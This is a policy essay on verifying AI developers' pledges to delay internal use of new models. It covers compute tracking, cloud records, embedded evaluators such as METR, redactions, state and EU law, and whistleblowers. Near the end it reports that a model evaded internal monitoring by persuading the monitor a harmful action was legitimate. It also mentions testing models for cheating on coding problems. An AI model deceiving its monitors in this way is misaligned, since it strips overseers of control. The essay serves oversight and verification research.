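Sales and shipping records can help show whether chips have gone to unmonitored sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty behind Parshall's 16-chip threshold, would let international inspectors spot-check samples of sales data. It also suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that they can't be repaired and used at an unmonitored site. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the investigative nonprofit C4ADS,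 Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to identify three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips likely still reach China. The investigation shows that such records can expose hidden shipments, but also that years of export controls have not stopped them.

A single company's accounts are a good place to start. Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits, records from suppliers of other data center equipment, and checks on whether a declared activity makes sense. An AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, for instance, would deserve a closer look. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million, which an auditor should notice.

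### Rented and partner machines

A company can rent chips instead of buying and shipping them, but the cloud provider keeps records. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model. Providers already check who their customers are and record what hardware each one uses and for how long. They also track energy use and the data entering and leaving. For privacy reasons, they do not collect the customer's code or training data.

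Under Seferis and Fist's proposal, providers would report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using identifiers in place of customers' names. The reports would help reveal training runs split among several accounts or providers, much as banks look for large transfers split into small ones. The system is meant to keep anyone from secretly training a frontier model within about 18 months.

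To enforce a two-week ban, an auditor would need much more detailed reports, covering small jobs as well as large ones and listing every account belonging to the developer, its subsidiaries, its contractors and its research partners. Even then, the records might show that a partner had rented 64 GPUs for ten days but not which model ran on them. Contracts and invoices could establish who ordered the work and who paid for it. But at a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, renting 16 GPUs for two weeks would cost about $16,000, an expense that would be easy to miss at a company that spends billions on computing.

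The auditor may also have to decide whether to blame the provider. Baker and colleagues point out that a provider can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does. A provider that fails to report a violation may be complicit.

If the ban applies to a particular model, the verifier can guard its weights instead of looking for every machine that might run them. Encrypting the weights so that only approved machines can decrypt them would keep the model off rented chips. Baker and colleagues consider such containment one of the few approaches that might work for small-scale use. Containment would not help enforce a cap on research computing, since the company could do the extra research on rented machines with another model.

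### The developer's own public service

People can use a model that the developer sells as a service without a copy of its weights, so Lifland wants auditors to rule out research brought in through public models.

Suppose a developer releases its new model on the eighth day of a 14-day wait. A contractor with an ordinary customer account asks the model to design a set of experiments and sends the design to the developer's research team. The developer's records of its chips would all be accurate. The log would list the exchange as customer traffic on a declared chip, and a rerun would confirm that the new model wrote the answer.

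An auditor could look for such cases by comparing the service's customer accounts with lists of the developer's staff, contractors and partners. The auditor could also investigate payments from the developer to its own customers, especially if a customer's use of the model rose at the same time. The transcripts might show whether an account was used this way, but the developer would not have them for customers with zero data retention. Because the developer holds all of these records, the auditor would need direct access to its account and billing systems.

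The auditor would also need a rule for research that the developer didn't order. A university might use the new model to find a better training method and publish it, and the developer's staff would read the paper. Calling that a violation would be unreasonable. A promise could instead cover research that the developer commissions, pays for or receives privately.

A simpler solution is to delay the public release as well. Lifland and Dean distinguish delays on internal use alone from "uniform" delays, which also apply to external use. With a uniform delay, no customer could do the forbidden research on the developer's behalf, but customers would have to wait for the better model and the developer for the revenue. Under Anthropic's current promise, customers could do this research during the delay only if the company releases a model within two weeks of finishing its training. Under the AI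 Futures Project's nine-month lag, they could do it for most of the nine months.

### Another company's model

Anthropic's promise covers only its own new models, so its researchers could use a competitor's newest model during the wait without breaking the promise, though this would make the promise less effective. A cap on research computing has a similar gap, because GPU-hours used on a competitor's chips would not count toward the company's total unless the rule required the company to include them.

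The competitor's usage records would be the best evidence, because they would show how much each customer used the model and, for customers without zero data retention, what they asked. Contracts and payments would help identify the developer's accounts. Network taps at the developer's data center could detect traffic from there to the competitor's service, but not traffic from an employee's laptop elsewhere.

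Companies will not want to show each other these records in full, because a company's research requests would reveal its plans. They could exchange only totals, such as the number of tokens each AI company bought in a month, and let a shared auditor read the transcripts if a total looked suspicious. The same concern gives developers a reason not to send their most valuable research questions to a competitor.

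Sharing records would not reveal an account that a contractor opened without mentioning the developer. It also would not cover models that anyone can download, because they can run without a provider that keeps logs. If every company accepted the same delay, all the models for sale would be older, and developers would gain much less from using a competitor's.

### Large training runs and small questions

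Most methods of finding hidden computing were designed for training runs, which need far more chips than asking a finished model for advice.

| Activity or method | Scale |
| --- | --- |
| Training run of 10²⁷ operations within two years, as estimated by Parshall | About 20,000 H100s |
| Reliable detection by satellite | About 10,000 H100s |
| Activity that Baker and colleagues aim to detect | Thousands of high-end chips for multiple months |
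| Smallest site Parshall looks for in electricity data | 16 H100s running around the clock |
| Internal use of a model in Dean and Larsen's sample database | 45 GPU-hours for 6.2 million tokens |

The last entry is invented, but it roughly shows the difference. A server with eight H100s would finish the job in under six hours. At the same rate, 16 H100s could process about 740 million tokens during a 14-day wait.

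In total, research agents may use a great deal of computing. On a hypothetical research cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the 12% share that Anthropic measured for AI-driven research in July would be 12,000 GPUs. This figure presumably includes the experiments the models ran as well as the computing used to run the models themselves, so it doesn't show how little computing a useful piece of advice requires.

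A short violation is also harder to detect than a long one. Parshall aims to find a hidden site within two years, because better chips and methods would overtake a training run that lasted longer. Parshall's test for unusually steady electricity use relies on monthly data, but a two-week violation would last less than a month. Waiting for visible effects would not help much either. Baker and colleagues note that a violation's wider effects may appear late if a company uses AI only internally, for instance to do AI research.

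Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about treaties. As violations require less computing, finding hidden chips becomes impractical sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known data centers does. Baker and colleagues mainly consider large-scale use, but they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even if few copies are running.

A cap on research computing is again more effective against small hidden uses than a ban that covers only the new model. If the new model secretly recommended a large experiment, the company would probably still run it on declared chips, and it would count toward the cap. Under the ban, the company could run the experiment openly and credit the idea to an employee or an older model.

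### Ideas that leave no computing trace

During Anthropic's wait, safety staff may use the new model, and they will remember what they see. Suppose an engineer testing whether the model cheats on programming problems notices that it speeds up a training program in a way nobody at the company had tried. The test is permitted and correctly logged. The engineer later describes the trick over lunch to a colleague on the capabilities team, who writes the code by hand. The model is not used again, so chips, network taps and cloud providers have no second use to record.

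The information can be tiny. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker explains that algorithmic secrets can be harder to protect than a model's weights because they may amount to "just a couple lines of code". The talk is about theft by outsiders, but one team can just as easily pass the same lines to another. Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing rather than algorithms partly because stored algorithms take so little physical space.

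A verifier could compare changes to the training code with transcripts of the safety tests. If an unusual trick appeared in a test and then in the training code a few days later, the verifier could reasonably ask where it came from. But the engineer might have thought of it independently. The comparison could also miss a trick if someone passed on only the general idea and the resulting code looked quite different. The company could also keep staff who test the new model away from capabilities work until the wait ends, which would be easier to check than what they remember. This would be a heavy burden if the same few experts were needed for both jobs.

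The leak matters more the longer the restriction lasts. Under a 14-day wait, the capabilities team could ask the new model for the same idea on day 15, so the leak would save the company two weeks at most. Under a nine-month lag, it could save most of a year. Under a freeze with no end date, a few conversations could give the company ideas that it was never supposed to get from the model.

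## Evaluators inside the company, whistleblowers and legal duties

There is no record of the engineer's tip over lunch on any chip or cable, but two people know about it. An outsider can learn of such things only from people: evaluators who work inside the company, employees who report what they saw, and executives who are accountable for what they sign. Frontier AI companies have all three in some form, but companies and lawmakers set up these arrangements mainly to assess how dangerous models are, rather than to check what staff use them for.

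### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" in October 2026, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools about as freely as the company's own risk assessment teams.

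In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a fuller account in Japanese, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that the main things the team may not see are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. On everything else, Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and because it rarely matters for assessing risk. Staff can share it with explicit approval when it does matter.

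These exclusions are better suited to risk assessment than to checking a ban on capabilities research. If the new model helped design the next one, much of the evidence would be in documents about architecture. If a contractor used the new model through an ordinary customer account, the evidence would be in customer data.

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
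| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only what a narrow study needs, as decided by Anthropic | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Findings without approval; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluator can say whether they were justified |
| 3 (METR) | About as much as an employee | The same as in tier 2 |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may redact. METR keeps the right to say how much access it had. If a redaction removed an important conclusion, readers would probably find out only from METR.

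In October, the other evaluators had less access and narrower rights to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reviews Anthropic's assessments of chemical and biological risk. Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Who would check the 14-day wait

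It is unclear whether anyone is specifically responsible for checking Anthropic's 14-day wait. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Gyges (2026) quotes this passage to criticize it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) also mentions verifying that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

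The wait is a commitment of this kind, and METR's six evaluators would be the obvious people to check it, but they arrived more than six weeks before Amodei announced it, and their permission to look into the company's commitments does not require them to check this one. An assignment to do so would have to specify when the wait starts for each model, which records Anthropic must keep, and when the evaluators will publish an answer. Without a publication date, an outsider can't tell whether silence means the evaluators found nothing or never looked.

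### How independent the evaluators are

Under Anthropic's definition of independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its latest work at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data.

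Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists yet. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could help fund such evaluators and keep them independent.

Gyges thinks METR fails as a check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to decline the audit, but Anthropic's definition doesn't cover friendships.

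The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, while Anthropic's evaluators are there by contract. Amodei has since proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators, which could solve this problem if the law also protected their access.

METR's record counts against the charge that it is too close to be critical. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticized the sample size and wording of a staff survey on which the report relied. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or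 training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk. Anthropic had the right to block this second review but did not do so.

However, these disagreements are about how to interpret evidence. METR has not yet had to decide whether to accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, which would strain the relationship much more.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's largest published work at Anthropic examines whether AI is speeding up the company's research. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, Bot Mutiny reports. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered both released and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), but METR did not have unrestricted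 access to the unreleased models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on a single scale. METR compared how fast scores on the index rose before and after October 2025. For instance, if they had been rising by 10 points a year before then, a rate 1.9 times as high would mean 19 points a year since.

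| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

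METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump.

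Access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In August, its public risk report said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public sentence was arguably true but misleading, and only someone who had seen both versions could tell. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

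The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. It could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the set categories in the October arrangement. METR was free to state its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw everything might still disagree with METR.

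A report on the 14-day wait would have the same problem. The best evidence would be a list of what each team asked the new model to do, and Anthropic would want to keep that list from competitors. Outsiders would have to trust METR's verdict without seeing the list. That might satisfy an American regulator but not a Chinese one.

Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see the full report. A subpoena would let Congress see the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors, provided that Congress kept it secret.

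### Why a rate of progress cannot settle the question

An acceleration does not show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Anthropic's researchers may use older models freely during the wait and the new one from day 15. Nearly all the help METR measured could have come from permitted use. The measurement also ended a month before Amodei announced the wait.

The effect of a violation would also be far too small to detect. Suppose a team secretly used the new model throughout the two weeks, and this sped up the company's research by 50%. The company would gain one extra week of progress. Over a year, it would make 53 weeks' worth of progress instead of 52, a difference of about 2%, while the confidence interval around METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A steady or falling rate wouldn't prove compliance either, because the prohibited work might have failed or an unrelated problem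 might have slowed the company down.

The rate of improvement is better evidence about large, long-lasting restrictions. If a company reported that it had cut capabilities research to a small fraction of its computing, and its models improved twice as fast as before for a year, an auditor would have good reason to doubt the report. Better algorithms could explain the discrepancy, but the company would need to show them to somebody.

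For a short ban, the raw data behind such a study would be much more useful than the rate. An evaluator who can see which teams use which models could notice if the pretraining team started using the new model on day three.

### Auditors by December 31

Other companies have promised to bring in outsiders too. Six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It contained four commitments and no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

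| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

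The commitments are voluntary and don't specify when the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor has looked at anything.

None of the dated commitments covers what companies may use their models for internally. They could still help verify a promise like Anthropic's, because an auditor already under contract could take on another question quickly. Anthropic acknowledges, though, that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. If six companies' auditors each define safety research differently, clean reports from all six would not show that the companies are holding back equally.

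### What the law requires about internal use

Governments can demand some information that a company would not volunteer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main American and European laws on frontier AI treated internal use as of January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
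| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but some duties apply only to "extensive" use, which the law does not define | Same as SB 53, for models with a link to New York | Probably, since "putting into service" includes a company's own use |
| Regular information for the authorities | Confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Same as SB 53 | A high-level safety framework; detailed reports when a model goes on the market |
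| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Reports required throughout a model's life |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, every two years | Not compared |

These duties concern how a company assesses and handles risks. They would not stop it from using a new model for capabilities research on the day the model's training ended.

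SB 53 comes closest to the subject of Anthropic's promise. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that the law gives no measure of "extensively". It could refer to the number of requests, the length of time or how much the company relies on the output. A company that lets 50 safety researchers test a new model for two weeks would have to decide for itself whether that use was extensive.

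The EU law exempts AI systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers systems such as models built for safety experiments, and should not cover AI that speeds up commercial development. This boundary is similar to the one in Anthropic's promise, and regulators would have the same trouble with work that serves both purposes. It is less certain whether an unreleased model falls under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Under one recital, building such a model into a system for the company's own use counts as placing it on the market. But Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mostly the high-level framework for models that stay inside the company, because the detailed reports depend on a market launch.

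They find three gaps in all the laws they studied. The first is this uncertainty about scope. Another is that the laws mostly require checks at fixed points, while companies change internal models all the time and decide for themselves which changes are big enough to report. For example, Anthropic's wait could begin and end between two quarterly summaries.

The third gap is that regulators can't independently find out which models a company has or what staff do with them. California and New York receive summaries instead of the underlying data, and neither state's law provides for independent verification. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, training data and weights. But officials would first need to know that the material existed, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once a model left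 the company.

### Making a lie more expensive

A quarterly summary that nobody verifies can still be useful, because whoever writes it could get into trouble for lying. Whistleblowers make a lie more likely to be discovered, and legal liability increases the penalty if it is.

As enacted, SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their published frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its framework, falsely claiming to have kept it could break the law. The maximum fine is small for a company of that size, but Anthropic now has public shareholders, and investors can sue over false statements that affect the share price. Kwon and Casper list stronger options for lawmakers, such as fines that grow with revenue, a block on releasing models until the company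 shows that it complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent how they use internal systems. Personal liability would probably deter best, because it falls on the people who decide whether to lie.

Liability for false statements works only if the statements are specific enough to be proven false. "We honored our commitment" is nearly useless, because an executive could sincerely believe that a project to make agents more reliable counted as safety work. A verifier should ask for something like "nobody on the pretraining team sent a request to this model before December 15, and no job that trained or tested another model used its output". An executive would have to check with the teams before signing that, and an employee who knows it is false can say exactly which part is wrong.

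SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. But its whistleblower protections apply to staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Many of the researchers and engineers who prepare the next model would not fit that description, although they are the people most likely to see a forbidden use. New York's law had no equivalent protection in January. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblowers essential to enforcement because they may be the only reliable source of information about violations. They add that an employee must recognize the problem, understand why it matters legally and accept a risk to their career.

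The chance that someone speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. If *n* people know about a violation and each reports it with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If each person has a 5% chance of revealing a secret, one shared by 20 people gets out 64% of the time and one shared by three people 14% of the time. The true figures could be lower, because colleagues influence each other and a manager planning a violation would choose people unlikely to talk. As with random sampling, the smallest violations are the least likely to be discovered.

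### Human judgment and technical evidence

People are much better than hardware at working out what a piece of work was for. An evaluator inside the company can read the project plan, ask the engineer to name the person who wanted the result, and ask that person what they did with it. If their answers conflict, the evaluator can talk to a third colleague. This requires no new chips, and METR has already done similar work.

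However, evaluators see only a small part of what happens. If METR's six evaluators spent the whole two-week wait reading transcripts, they would have about 480 working hours, enough to read 2,880 transcripts at ten minutes each. In the earlier example of a million uses with 100 violations, a random sample of that size would have only a 25% chance of including at least one violation. Interviews and tips could improve the odds a lot. A classifier that picked out the most suspicious transcripts could too, but it would bring back the problem of false alarms.

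Evaluators also rely on the company for information. When SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's February report on chemical and biological risk, it received an unredacted copy and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic cooperated generously, but SecureBio had to think of the questions, and the answers came from the company under review. Evaluators who don't know that a company has a second cluster, for example, won't ask to see its logs.

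An evaluator who asks the right question can still get a false answer, because staff may lie or may honestly repeat something false that a manager told them. Automated monitoring can also be misled. In its October review, METR criticized a benchmark that Anthropic had used to estimate whether models could evade its internal monitoring. The benchmark missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which a model had since done in a real incident. METR recommended that Anthropic have people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps.

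Technical records make a false answer riskier. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that on day five the new model was used only to grade safety tests. If Anthropic handed over hashes of its records that evening, the evaluator can ask for the engineer's requests from that day and check them against the answer. The company can't rewrite the requests undetected, and a certificate counter or a network tap would make it harder to leave any out. If the requests are about the next model's training data, the evaluator can see the problem without a classifier, and the engineer has to explain a specific record.
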